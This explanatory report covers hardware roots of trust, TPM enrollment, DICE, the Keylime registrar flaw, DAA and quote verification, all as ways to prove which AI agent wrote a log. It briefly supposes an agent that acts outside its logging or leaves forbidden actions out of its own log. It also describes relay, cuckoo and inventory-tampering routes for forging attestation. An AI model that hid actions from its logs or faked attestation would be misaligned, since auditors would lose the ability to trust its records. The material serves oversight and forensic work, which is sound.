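# Hardware roots of trust and remote attestation for identifying which AI agent produced a log

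## What must be shown to say which agent wrote a log?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to send email, edit files, run code or publish software. Many agents keep a log of what they do, and the software around the model often signs that log. Hardware roots of trust and remote attestation can add evidence from beneath that software. A hardware root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. In remote attestation, a machine sends signed statements about its own hardware and software to a distant party, which checks them. Companies commonly use it to decide which laptops may join their networks. Its use for AI agents' logs is recent, and much of the work consists of designs and small experiments.

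People sometimes attribute an agent's actions from much weaker clues. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new signups. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, citing package names that contained "oai" and code that looked machine-written. The names are weak evidence because anyone can put "oai" in a package name. OpenAI has said that it is investigating.

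### A disputed entry

A signed log looks like a much better basis for identifying the agent. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) invents a teaching case in which a firm's document agent summarises files and emails them out. On 6 March 2026, email tx-23, which has an attachment, goes to a press address outside the firm. The agent's log records the email with the agent's version number, the user account, the recipient, a hash of the attachment and a confirmation from the agent's chat interface. The mail gateway, which the agent does not control, records the delivery. The permission server has no grant covering the email.

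Zhao uses the case to ask whether a person authorised the email. Suppose the employee denies having confirmed anything, and the agent's vendor also denies that its software wrote the log entry. The entry's signature verifies, but this settles very little because the signing key is stored in the agent's own process or in a file beside it. An altered copy of the agent, a script running under the same account, or an administrator who had copied the key to another computer could have produced the same signature.

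Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, locates the defect in the shared software stack, because the software that supplies every field of the record is the same software whose integrity is in question. An operator could swap the model or disable a safety filter, and the log would still be well formed and correctly signed.

Stealing a key from a disk takes little skill. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of the Nx software packages harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. Any local process could read the tokens and keys stored on those machines.

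The formal model in Zhao's paper assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never records one it did not take. This simplification is reasonable for an audit of permissions, but for attribution it excludes part of the dispute, because the vendor alleges such a fabrication.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits in the common SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value, so a hash can stand in for a file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature over the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. Anyone who can use the private key can sign, so the check does not show who signed.

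To protect a sequence of entries, a logger chains them. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and H is the hash function, the logger computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. The latest value, the log head, commits to every earlier entry. If someone alters entry 12 of 400, every value from *h*₁₂ onwards changes, and a person who wrote down a later head beforehand will notice.

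If nobody outside recorded a head of the chain, the party with the signing key can delete entry 12, recompute the rest and sign the new head, and the result will still verify. In another part of Zhao's case, a signed and chained log verifies but holds three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra message by a route that its logging does not cover, an entry may have gone missing, or an employee may have been using the same account.

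Zhao also reports a preprint by Dai and colleagues that tested this with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test is small, but the result is expected, because a hash chain protects entries only after they are added, whether they are true or false.

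### What the hardware adds

Three kinds of hardware can keep a signing key out of reach of ordinary software, and they differ in what else they do.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor, either a separate chip or a part of the firmware. Besides keys it holds platform configuration registers (PCRs), which no software can set freely. Software can only extend a register with a measurement, meaning the hash of a component, taken before that component runs:

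PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement).

A register's final value depends on every measurement and on their order. On request, the TPM signs selected register values in a statement called a quote. A TPM does not inspect software itself. Another component has to supply the values, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. If that component supplies the hash of an approved agent while starting a different one, the TPM will sign the wrong hash. A TPM also does not protect a running program from the machine's administrator.

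A secure element is a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and signs with them. It usually keeps no record of the software on the host, so its signature shows that the chip received a request to sign, but not which program sent it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the host's operating system and can attest to what it loaded. A confidential VM applies this protection to a whole virtual machine, such as one running under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. This kind of attestation comes closest to the agent, because the agent's own code can run inside the protected environment. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes two weaknesses. A malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside through side channels (indirect traces such as timing). Machine-learning work also passes from the main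 processor to accelerators, so the protection has to cover that path too. Apart from these weaknesses, a TEE will run a dishonest logging program as securely as an honest one.

Ganesan's design for agent credentials, which has not been fully implemented yet, ranks these options by assurance level. Software keys are at the bottom, and TEEs that also isolate the agent's code are at the top. TPMs share a middle level with key stores such as Android StrongBox. This ranking seems right for how hard a key is to steal, but devices on the middle level can differ a good deal in how well they help attribute a log, since a TPM can also sign a history of what the machine loaded.

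### Who checks the evidence

The usual terms come from RFC 9334, an architecture by Birkholz and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force published. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. Inside it, an attesting environment measures a target environment, and the design must keep the two separate so that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The *relying party* acts on that result under its own policy.

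To appraise evidence, the verifier needs *endorsements* and *reference values* from elsewhere. An endorsement is a signed statement in which someone, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's abilities. One example is a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip. Reference values are the known measurements against which the verifier compares the evidence. In a layered machine, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel may measure an application such as an agent. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier has to rely on an endorsement of it, which makes it a root of trust.

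Endorsements and reference values both have limits that matter for attribution. A manufacturer's endorsement covers a whole class of devices. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Reference values are only as informative as the knowledge behind them. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit; otherwise, a match shows that the machine loaded the expected file but not what that file does.

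RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several attestation roles. If the firm that runs the agent also supplies the reference values and operates the verifier, an outsider still has to take the firm's word for which agent wrote the log, despite the cryptography.

### Five claims inside one sentence

"This agent wrote this log" bundles together five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **This key signed the record.** Anyone with the public key can check this.
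2. **This machine held the key.** This takes a key that cannot leave its chip, and a trustworthy record of which machine contains the chip.
3. **The machine had loaded this software.** This takes measurements from a component that the software could not influence, and reference values to compare them with.
4. **This agent instance made the record.** An instance is one running copy, with its own session, memory and credentials.
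5. **The record is true and complete.** The logged events happened, and the log omits none that it should contain.

The claims come apart in practice. A stolen software key gives a valid signature from the wrong machine. Malware on the right machine can ask the TPM for a signature, which leaves the claim about the machine intact and the claim about the agent false. Sokolov demonstrated one such split on an emulated TPM. With a different digest in the register that stood for the model, the signature on the quote still verified, while the register no longer matched its reference value. (The digest was a stand-in for a model file, and an emulator gives no hardware guarantee, so the experiment tests the logic of the check and little more.)

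The claim about the instance is easy to overlook because "the agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration with its prompt and tools), the workload (one running process or container) and the delegated identity (what a person or organisation has authorised it to do). One agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous workloads. The paper argues that the uniqueness of an instance can't be enforced without binding it to hardware, because anyone with the weights can run many copies. Binding to hardware does seem necessary, but it is not sufficient, because two copies on the same machine may share a chip.

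Showing that a log's entries are true does not show that the log is complete, and Zhao gives a short proof that completeness cannot be established from the log alone. Suppose every action in one history complied with policy, and a second history is identical except that the agent also took one forbidden action and left it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so a rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both and can never safely return "supported". Signatures and hash chains do not help, because the omitted action changes neither.

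Some definitions combine several of these claims. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" for a chosen class of actions, such as tool calls or file writes. The log must be complete for that class, with an entry for every executed action. Each entry must bind the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's place in the session, so that neither the agent nor the operator can later deny or alter them undetected. The paper gives a hash chain as one way to achieve this. Given Zhao's argument, a chain could do so only if a mechanism the agent cannot bypass writes the entries.

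### The attackers, and two machines

The strength of the evidence depends on who might have forged it. Malware with administrator rights can read files and ordinary process memory, change the agent after it starts, and send signing requests to the TPM, though it cannot copy a key out of a sound TPM. Ganesan's threat model excludes this attacker on developer machines and covers hostile code that has only the agent's user privileges. That scope is reasonable for protecting credentials but too narrow for a dispute in which the administrator may be a suspect.

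A *dishonest operator* legitimately has the administrator's powers. The operator also chooses which software to load and which logs to hand over, and could run the agent twice and submit the more flattering record. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, models a similar adversary, who controls the agent's runtime, writes arbitrary records, and captures and replays old evidence, but cannot extract the TPM's attestation key. The model excludes counterfeit hardware, physical attacks and a colluding verifier.

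*Someone with physical access* can attach probes to the board, disturb the chip's power supply or clock, or open the chip. Birkholz and colleagues observe that an owner may trust a device on its own premises but distrust devices that others own. In a dispute over an agent's log, the suspect often owns the premises, so a dishonest operator with a server room has physical access too.

Any of these attackers could also use a second machine for a relay attack, in which one machine runs the altered agent while the other answers the verifier's questions.

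In the case of email tx-23, the firm's document agent should run on host A. An attacker controls another machine, host B, which has equally genuine security hardware. A remote verifier, working for an outside auditor (the relying party), receives the log, its signed head and some attestation evidence. It knows only what arrives over the network. Host B can offer a real chip with a valid manufacturer's certificate, measurements of the approved agent software, and a signature that verifies. All of that evidence can be correct and still describe host B. The verifier has to know which chip is inside host A before it can draw any conclusion about that machine.

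## How does a chip identify one particular machine?

A verifier checking whether host A wrote the log about email tx-23 needs a key that exists only inside host A. Manufacturers usually ship TPMs with a suitable key. The verifier then has to connect that key to the key that signs the attestation evidence and to the computer that contains the chip. Cryptography handles the connection between the keys well, but the connection to the computer depends on somebody keeping records.

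### Enrolling a TPM

The *endorsement key* (EK) is a TPM's long-lived identity. Its private half stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer usually stores a certificate for the public half in the TPM's own memory. A separate *attestation key* (AK, or AIK in older documents) signs quotes. According to tpm.dev's *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, every TPM that follows the 2.0 standard must have an EK that can only decrypt, and some also have one that can sign. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) attributes these restrictions to privacy. If the EK signed every quote, anyone who collected two quotes could see that they came from the same chip.

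A key that cannot sign cannot be used to certify the AK with a signed statement, so the verifier sends an encrypted challenge that only the right TPM can open. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) outlines the usual exchange, which runs roughly as follows.

1. **The TPM creates an AK.** The host sends the AK's public half to the verifier, together with the EK certificate. This proves nothing yet. Anyone can copy a certificate, and the supposed AK could be an ordinary software key.
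2. **The verifier checks the EK certificate.** If the signatures lead back to a manufacturer it trusts, the EK belongs to a genuine TPM. The verifier does not know whether that TPM is at the other end of the connection. It also reads the AK's attributes, which should describe a key that cannot leave its TPM and signs only statements produced inside it. So far the host has merely asserted them.
3. **The verifier makes the challenge (MakeCredential).** It picks a random secret *s* and computes the AK's *name*, a hash that covers the public key and its attributes. It then encrypts both to the EK. In the simplified form that tpm.dev's *TPM2_MakeCredential()* gives, the challenge is C = Enc_EK(name(AK), *s*).
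4. **The TPM opens the challenge (ActivateCredential).** It decrypts C with the private EK and compares the name inside with the name of the AK it has loaded. It releases *s* only if they match.
5. **The host returns *s*.** A correct answer proves that the TPM with the certified EK also holds the AK, with the attributes the verifier read. The verifier can now issue a certificate for the AK or simply record it.

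Suppose an attacker makes an AK in ordinary software and submits it with a copy of host A's EK certificate. The challenge will contain the software key's name. Host A's TPM can decrypt the challenge but will not release the secret, because that key isn't loaded. The attacker could try to load the software key into the TPM first, but a TPM rejects an outside private key whose attributes mark it as unable to leave the chip. The attacker would need to give the key different attributes, so a verifier that skips the attribute check in step 2 loses much of the protection.

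Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes the exchange as a transfer of trust from the EK to the AK. Without it, a certificate authority could certify a key that someone created outside a TPM and could use anywhere. The verifier does not need to repeat the challenge for every quote, because the AK cannot move to another chip.

The usual challenge does not show which firmware version the TPM is running, and a version with a known weakness would undermine everything the TPM signs. The 2025 guidance from the Trusted Computing Group describes a variant that lets the verifier check the version. The verifier generates a one-time symmetric key, encrypts it to the EK and sends it to the host. The host imports the key into the TPM, which uses it to authenticate a statement about the AK. The statement includes the firmware version, so the verifier can reject versions it does not trust. The variant takes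 no more network messages than the usual exchange. The verifier can also supply a nonce before the TPM creates the AK, to prove that the AK is newer than the nonce.

### Other device identities

Devices can also get an identity without a TPM. Whether that identity survives a software update matters for attribution. An auditor can use a stable key to connect logs over several years. A key that depends on the software changes when the software is updated, but it also gives the auditor some information about what the machine was running.

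| Identity | What it picks out | Does it change when the host's software changes? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM endorsement key | One TPM | No (a "firmware-limited" EK changes with the TPM's own firmware) |
| IEEE 802.1AR device identifier | One product, by model and serial number | No |
| DICE layered keys | One device together with the software it started | Yes, from the changed layer onwards |
| Secure element key | One chip or card | No |
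| Physical unclonable function | One piece of silicon | No |

IEEE 802.1AR is a standard for device certificates, which the Trusted Computing Group compares to the serial number plate on a product. Such a certificate contains the model name, the serial number and a public key, and the manufacturer normally signs it. The matching private key should be kept in protected storage, though the standard does not require a TPM. An initial device identifier (IDevID) comes from the factory and should last as long as the device. The owner can add a local one (LDevID), which works like a company's asset tag and can use the owner's name for the machine. Either is more helpful to an auditor than a bare EK certificate, because the auditor can match a serial number or asset tag to a physical machine.

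**DICE**, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, needs much less hardware than a TPM and mixes the software into the identity. Each chip holds a random value called the Unique Device Secret (UDS). At start-up, protected code hashes the UDS together with a measurement of the first software layer, and a hardware latch then hides the UDS. The result is a Compound Device Identifier (CDI). Each layer receives its own CDI and computes one for the layer after it:

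CDI₁ = H(UDS ‖ H(layer 1))

CDIₙ₊₁ = H(CDIₙ ‖ H(layer *n*+1))

Each layer derives keys from its Compound Device Identifier (CDI), certifies the next layer and erases its secrets. Two identical devices running identical software have different keys. An update to layer 2 changes the keys of that layer and every layer above it, but not those of layer 1. After an update, the verifier can still recognise the device by following the certificates back to one that the manufacturer installed.

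Some engineers see the forced change of keys as an advantage, and for attribution it often is, because an attacker who modifies layer 2 cannot derive the approved version's keys. But DICE relies on the device's software to stop keys from leaking, whereas a TPM hides them even from the device. A bug in a correctly measured layer could therefore put that layer's key on another machine, at least until the next update. An optional hardware add-on, the DICE Protection Environment, reduces this risk.

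**Secure elements** have keys that do not depend on the host's software, but the chip can sometimes be moved to another host. *simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019) implemented the functions of a TPM on a SIM-type smart card. Manufacturers usually solder a TPM to the motherboard, but a phone's owner can move the SIM card, and the identity it holds, to another phone. The paper proposed linking the card to the phone through either the phone's secure boot and TEE or a distance-bounding protocol, which times the answers to limit how far away the responding device can be. Any plug-in token that signs an agent's log would have the same problem, because it too can be moved between machines.

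**Physical unclonable functions** (PUFs) produce a secret from a chip's own irregularities. In some designs, tiny manufacturing differences determine whether each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 on power-up, so the pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells flip between readings, and the chip uses stored error-correction data to recover the same secret every time. Software updates do not affect the pattern. "Unclonable" means that nobody can practically manufacture a second chip with the same pattern, but an attacker can still copy the key derived from the pattern if software can read that key. Someone also has to certify or record a public key for each new chip. A PUF is therefore better seen as a replacement for the fuses or memory that would otherwise hold a root secret, such as the UDS in DICE, than as an alternative to device certificates.

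### A genuine TPM, but in which machine?

Host B can pass the credential challenge honestly and get a certificate for its own AK. Microsoft's *Glossary* defines this certificate as a statement that the key is associated with "a valid TPM", and Host B has one. The Trusted Computing Group says its guidance on the challenge does not cover identifying the expected TPM in the expected device.

Keylime's *Attestation Security*, which documents an open-source system for attesting fleets of machines, explains that the Trusted Computing Group deliberately designed EK certificates to contain nothing that identifies the surrounding computer. The TPM 2.0 standard requires a binding between the TPM and the platform before anyone trusts a quote, but it has no built-in way to bind them.

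An inventory has to link each chip to its machine. In the simplest case, an administrator with physical access to host A boots it from a trusted disk, reads the chip's endorsement key (EK) and records the key's hash next to the machine's asset tag. Doing this remotely is riskier, because malware on host A could forward the challenge to host B, and the inventory would then list host B's chip as host A's (the *cuckoo attack*).

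A manufacturer can issue an IDevID, which ties a key to a serial number. It can also issue a *platform certificate*, another Trusted Computing Group format, which can describe the machine's make, model, serial number and components, and which contains the EK of the TPM inside. Resellers that change the hardware can add signed "delta" certificates, creating a chain of custody. A verifier can check some of the contents against the device, such as the serial number, but has to trust the signer for others, such as compliance with a security standard. The owner still has to record which serial number belongs to the machine it calls host A.

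Many AI agents run on virtual machines, which need extra care. A virtual TPM is software that behaves like a TPM, and a cloud provider may run it without any hardware root of trust underneath. Keylime notes that there is no certification programme for virtual TPMs, so customers usually have only the provider's word that one works correctly. Google Cloud keeps an inventory in which customers can look up a given virtual machine's EK. A virtual TPM is also easy to copy. Even if a TEE protects the virtual machine, a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) could clone it along with its virtual TPM, leaving more than one machine with the same EK, unless the design ties each quote to one instance.

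With any of these methods, whoever can edit the inventory can change which machine is identified. A dishonest operator could run the altered agent on host B and then enter host B's EK under host A's name, and all the signatures would still verify. An auditor would do better to hold its own copy of the inventory, or at least a signed and dated copy from before the dispute. It also needs the history of changes, because a legitimate repair can look exactly like impersonation. For example, replacing host A's motherboard gives it a different TPM.

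### The Keylime registrar flaw

A flaw in Keylime shows how an inventory can fail even when the cryptography works. Keylime installs a small program on each machine. (Keylime calls this program an agent, but it is not an AI agent.) The program sends the machine's EK, EK certificate and AK to a server called the *registrar*, which stores them under a unique identifier, or UUID. The program generates the UUID at random or takes one from the user. An administrator can later look up the keys by UUID and pass the AK to the verifier. The Keylime project warns that, by default, none of its components checks which machine is behind the UUID.

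In November 2025, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-13609 keylime* (2025) reported that Keylime's registrar accepted a second registration under an existing UUID from a different TPM with a different EK certificate. The description in NVD's *CVE-2025-13609* confirms that the new registration overwrote the legitimate identity and let the attacker impersonate the original machine. Host B could register under host A's UUID with its own TPM, pass the credential challenge and replace host A's entry. An administrator who then looked up host A's UUID would get host B's key.

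The older code detected the change. A patch in openSUSE's *File CVE-2025-13609.patch of Package keylime.42222* removes lines that compared the new EK with the stored one, logged a warning on the server, incremented a counter and continued with the registration. This looks more like a design choice to put easy re-registration ahead of identity than a coding mistake.

The flaw is serious. OSV's *CVE-2025-13609* (2025) scores it 8.2 out of 10 and classes it as exploitable over the network, but only by an attacker who already has high privileges, as a dishonest operator would. NVD lists Keylime versions before 7.14.0 as affected, and Red Hat released fixes for its own products between 16 December 2025 and 12 January 2026.

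*Fix registrar duplicate UUID vulnerability* (Correia, 2025) makes the EK, its certificate and the AK permanent once the registrar has stored them. If a different TPM tries to register with the same UUID, the registrar rejects the request and logs a security warning. A lock on each UUID also prevents two simultaneous requests from bypassing the check. The fields for an 802.1AR identity can still change on re-registration, but this probably matters little while the AK has to stay the same.

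The repair leaves two gaps. The registrar still has no independent evidence of who made the first registration, so if host B registers before host A, the new rule protects host B's entry. An administrator can also delete the old record and register a new TPM, which is necessary after a hardware replacement. Both gaps depend on who controls the inventory, and no check inside the registrar can determine that.

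### The privacy cost

A permanent identity helps an auditor, but it also helps anyone who wants to track the machine. If host A shows its EK certificate to every service it contacts, the operators of those services can compare records and reconstruct its activity. The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes personal computers and phones, which need protection against being linked to their owners without permission, from equipment such as routers, which has to identify itself as part of its normal work. Machines that run AI agents can be in either group. A server in a company's data centre needs about as little privacy as a router, but if an agent runs on an employee's laptop, the chip that identifies the machine can also be used to track the employee's personal activity.

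The usual compromise is to show the EK only to a certificate authority, sometimes called a privacy CA. The authority runs the credential challenge and issues a certificate for the AK that does not mention the EK. The machine can use a different AK for each verifier, which tpm2-software (2020) describes as useful for applications such as banking. The bank recognises a returning machine, but it cannot match the machine's AK with the one that another company sees. As tpm2-software also points out, a constant IP address or host name would still link the two AKs.

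The authority can still connect an AK to its EK if it keeps records. This weakens privacy, because the authority and a verifier could work together to identify the machine. But it helps with attribution, because nobody has to learn the machine's identity in ordinary use, and an investigator could still ask the authority for it after an incident.

The credential challenge also has a mode that hides from the authority which EK belongs to the host. The host sends its own EK certificate mixed in with genuine certificates from other TPMs, and the authority encrypts the same challenge to all of them. A correct answer shows that the AK is in one of these TPMs but not which one, so with ten certificates the authority can only narrow it down to ten machines.

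In *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed in 2004, an issuer checks the TPM once, in a "join" step, and gives it a credential tied to a secret value *f* inside the chip. When the TPM later signs something, it includes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the TPM has a valid credential without revealing the credential or *f*. Even the issuer and the verifier together cannot tell which TPM signed. The original scheme needed a fix and at least one successor proved insecure, but the TPM 2.0 standard now supports a later version.

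DAA lets the parties decide how much a verifier can link. In simplified form, they agree on a text called a *basename*, and the TPM includes with its signature the pseudonym

N = H(basename)^*f*,

where the hash gives an element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from N. If the basename stays the same, so does N, and the verifier can tell that two signatures came from one TPM. If the basename is fresh each time, the signatures are unlinkable. The same formula helps to exclude broken chips. Once someone has extracted and published a TPM's secret, a verifier can compute the matching pseudonym and reject it.

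An unlinkable DAA signature is almost useless in the dispute over email tx-23, because it shows only that some TPM approved by the issuer signed, which would be true of either host A or host B. With a fixed basename, an auditor could tell whether two logs came from the same machine. The auditor could also record host A's pseudonym for its own basename while physically at the machine, and use it to recognise host A later. Verifiers with other basenames would still be unable to track the machine. The identification again depends on an entry in an inventory.

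## What does a signed quote say about the software on a machine?

With a trustworthy inventory, an auditor can link an attestation key (AK) to host A. The auditor then has to find out which software host A had loaded when email tx-23 went out. The evidence is a quote, which contains mainly one hash that summarises a set of registers. To interpret the quote, a verifier needs a log of what went into those registers and a list of approved values.

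### A three-step boot

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) explains that a machine's platform configuration registers (PCRs) return to fixed starting values, usually all zeros or all ones, when the machine restarts. Software then changes them by the extend rule, which sets each new value to H(old value ‖ measurement).

Suppose host A uses a single register that starts at 0, and let *f*, *b* and *k* be the hashes of its firmware, boot loader and operating system kernel. A normal boot produces these values:

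P₁ = H(0 ‖ *f*)

P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ *b*)

P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ *k*)

The result depends on the order of the measurements. If the kernel were measured before the boot loader, the result would be H(H(P₁ ‖ *k*) ‖ *b*), which is not P₃.

Now suppose an attacker has installed a malicious boot loader with the hash *b′*. The firmware measures the loader before starting it, so the register already holds H(P₁ ‖ *b′*) when the malicious code begins to run. That code can extend the register with anything, including *b* and *k*, but no command takes *b′* out again. To reach P₃, the attacker would need some value *x* for which

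H(H(P₁ ‖ *b′*) ‖ *x*) = H(P₂ ‖ *k*).

This would be a collision (two inputs with the same hash), which is impractical to find. Adding more extensions doesn't help, because one of them would still have to produce a collision. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also stops the malicious loader, and the firmware measures the loader again on the next boot.

All of this depends on the firmware measuring the loader before running it. Otherwise, the malicious loader could extend the register with *b* and *k* itself and produce P₃.

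Software can reset some of a TPM's registers without a restart, so a verifier should not rely on those for the boot history. A TPM also keeps a separate bank of registers for each hash algorithm, and an extension changes only the banks for which the caller supplied a hash. If the firmware never extends one of the banks, that bank's registers stay at their starting values, and an attacker could later extend them with the hashes of approved software.

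### From the firmware to the agent's files

On a real machine, something has to load the firmware before the firmware can measure the boot loader and start the chain. In Keylime's server example, a baseboard management controller (a small separate processor that manages the server) loads the firmware. Birkholz and colleagues add that a boot loader must not be able to alter its own measurement. A TPM meets this requirement because the measurement is already in a register when the boot loader starts.

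Many machines also use Secure Boot, which blocks boot loaders that lack an approved signature. But an attacker can install an old boot loader with a known flaw, and Secure Boot will accept it because the vendor signed it. Vendors can't easily revoke the signing keys, because many machines would no longer start. Keylime's documentation therefore recommends checking the boot loader's measured hash against a list of current versions.

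Linux can continue the chain after boot with the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures files when programs first access them. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, IMA compares each access with a policy. If a rule applies, it hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends a register, normally PCR 10. The first entry is the *boot aggregate*, a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which links the file log to the preceding boot. A verifier should check the boot measurements first, because a modified kernel could contain a version of IMA that leaves files out.

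The Linux kernel's *ima policy* (2008) defines rules that can make IMA measure some files and skip others, so how much the log covers depends on the policy. The built-in policy described in Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* skips special file systems such as /proc, and the wiki recommends writing custom rules for general-purpose machines.

Custom rules seem essential for an AI agent. Suppose the document agent on host A is a Python script that someone starts by passing it to the Python interpreter. A rule that covers only executables will record the interpreter but not the script. The policy also needs to cover the agent's libraries and the file that contains its prompt. If the agent calls a language model on another company's servers, nothing in host A's registers identifies that model.

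### Replaying the event log

If a register does not hold the expected value, the verifier learns that something was different but not what. The *event log* lists the measurements in order, so the verifier can find the difference. The verifier checks the log by starting from the register's reset value, applying the extend rule to each entry and comparing the result with the quote.

In the example above, an accurate log from the compromised boot would list *f*, *b′* and *k*. Replaying it would reproduce the register value, and the verifier could see that the boot loader had changed. If the attacker changed *b′* to *b* in the log, the replay would give P₃, which would not match the quote. The log therefore needs no protection and can pass through untrusted software.

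Linux IMA's *Verifying IMA Measurements* includes the output of a test program that replays a boot log in this way. PCRs 3 and 7 have the same value in that output, which means both received the same sequence of measurements.

IMA's log takes more work because it is much longer and keeps growing while the machine runs. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, a boot log may have about 50 entries, whereas a reasonable IMA policy produces about 5,000 at boot and up to 100,000 over time. The kernel adds each entry to the log before it extends the register, so if host A sends a log with 5,003 entries, the quote may cover only the first 5,000. The verifier should replay the log until the result matches the quote, then discard the last three entries, which are not a sign of tampering. Until the next restart, the log only gets longer, so the verifier can store the last value it confirmed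 and start from there next time.

The verifier also has to recompute the hash of each entry from its contents. An IMA entry includes the file's path and the file's hash, and the register receives a hash of the whole entry. A verifier that reused the entry hash recorded in the log would not notice if somebody had changed the path.

A successful replay shows which values went into the register but not which program sent them. Keylime's documentation warns that any program on the machine can append an entry to the IMA log and extend the register to match, and a verifier can't distinguish this entry from a real one. The documentation describes this as harmless in IMA's ordinary use, detecting unauthorised files, because a false entry doesn't hide a real one. It matters more for attribution, because an auditor wants to use the log as proof that host A loaded the approved agent. Malware could add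 an entry for that agent without loading it, or start the agent and leave it idle.

### The fields of a quote

The quote makes the log credible to a remote verifier, who can use the fields that the TPM signs. *TPM2 Quote* lists these fields.

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and type | A fixed marker and a code that means "quote" | Shows that the TPM produced the statement, and what kind it is |
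| Signer | A hash that identifies the AK | Can be matched with the inventory |
| Qualifying data | Data chosen by the requester, usually a nonce | Shows that the quote is recent |
| Clock | Milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since its owner last cleared it | Puts quotes in order |
| Reset count | Full restarts since the last clear | Reveals a reboot between two quotes |
| Restart count | Partial restarts, such as waking from sleep, since the last full one | Reveals shorter interruptions |
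| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Lets the verifier reject versions with known flaws |
| Selected registers | Register numbers and banks | Shows what the digest covers |
| Register digest | One hash of all the selected values | Can be compared with the replayed log |

The marker, which appears in Yubico's *Source code for fido2.attestation.tpm*, is the byte FF followed by the letters "TCG". Without it, an attacker could write a false quote and ask the TPM to sign it as ordinary data. A TPM will not use an AK to sign outside data that begins with the marker, so the TPM itself must have produced any AK-signed statement that begins with it.

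The qualifying data can be a plain nonce, but a requester can also put the hash of a log there, which ties the log to the quote.

The TPM clock read by tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* is a running total, not a time of day. A "safe" flag shows whether the TPM might have reported a later clock value before, which can happen after a sudden loss of power. The reset and restart counts are often more useful to an auditor. If they are the same in two quotes from host A, the host did not reboot between them, so the second quote's log should begin with everything in the first's.

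Some TPMs disguise these numbers to make machines harder to track. Code in Android's *Attest spt* calculates an offset from a secret in the TPM and the identity of the signing key, then adds it to the two counts and the firmware version. A verifier then can't read the true reset count. But the offset stays the same for a given key, so a verifier can still compare two quotes signed with the same AK to find how many times the machine rebooted between them. TPMs disguise the values only for some keys, so an auditor who wants the true values can arrange for an AK that doesn't hide them when enrolling the machine.

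The digest combines the selected registers into one value. If the verifier asks for PCRs 0, 4 and 10, the TPM computes

D = H(PCR₀ ‖ PCR₄ ‖ PCR₁₀).

Version 1.2 of the TPM standard returned the register values along with the signature. In version 2.0 the values could be too long for the reply, so the TPM returns only a digest of them. The host has to read the registers separately, and a register may change between the quote and the reading. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the registers before and after the quote, or repeating the quote until the digest matches the values. The IMA documentation advises against this for PCR 10, a register that changes constantly while a machine starts up. The verifier doesn't need the host's reading because it can calculate the value from the log.

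An auditor may have to rely on a quote years after the TPM signed it, by which time quantum computers may be able to forge today's common signatures. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced a version of the TPM standard that lets AKs use ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist such computers. The whole industry will take some time to move to such schemes.

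### Checking a quote

A verifier needs both the quote and the logs. For example, a Google Cloud verification service accepts a quote for each bank together with the boot event log.

1. Verify the signature with the AK enrolled for host A. If this fails, another key signed the quote or somebody has altered it, and the verifier should ignore the rest.
2. Check the marker and type. If they are wrong, the message is not a quote, though it could be a genuine TPM statement about something else.
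3. Compare the qualifying data with the nonce. A mismatch usually means that the quote is old or answers a different challenge.
4. Compare the clock, counts and firmware version with the previous quote. A higher reset count means that the machine restarted, which may be routine. A lower one needs an explanation, such as a cleared TPM. If the TPM's firmware has a serious known flaw, the verifier should reject the quote.
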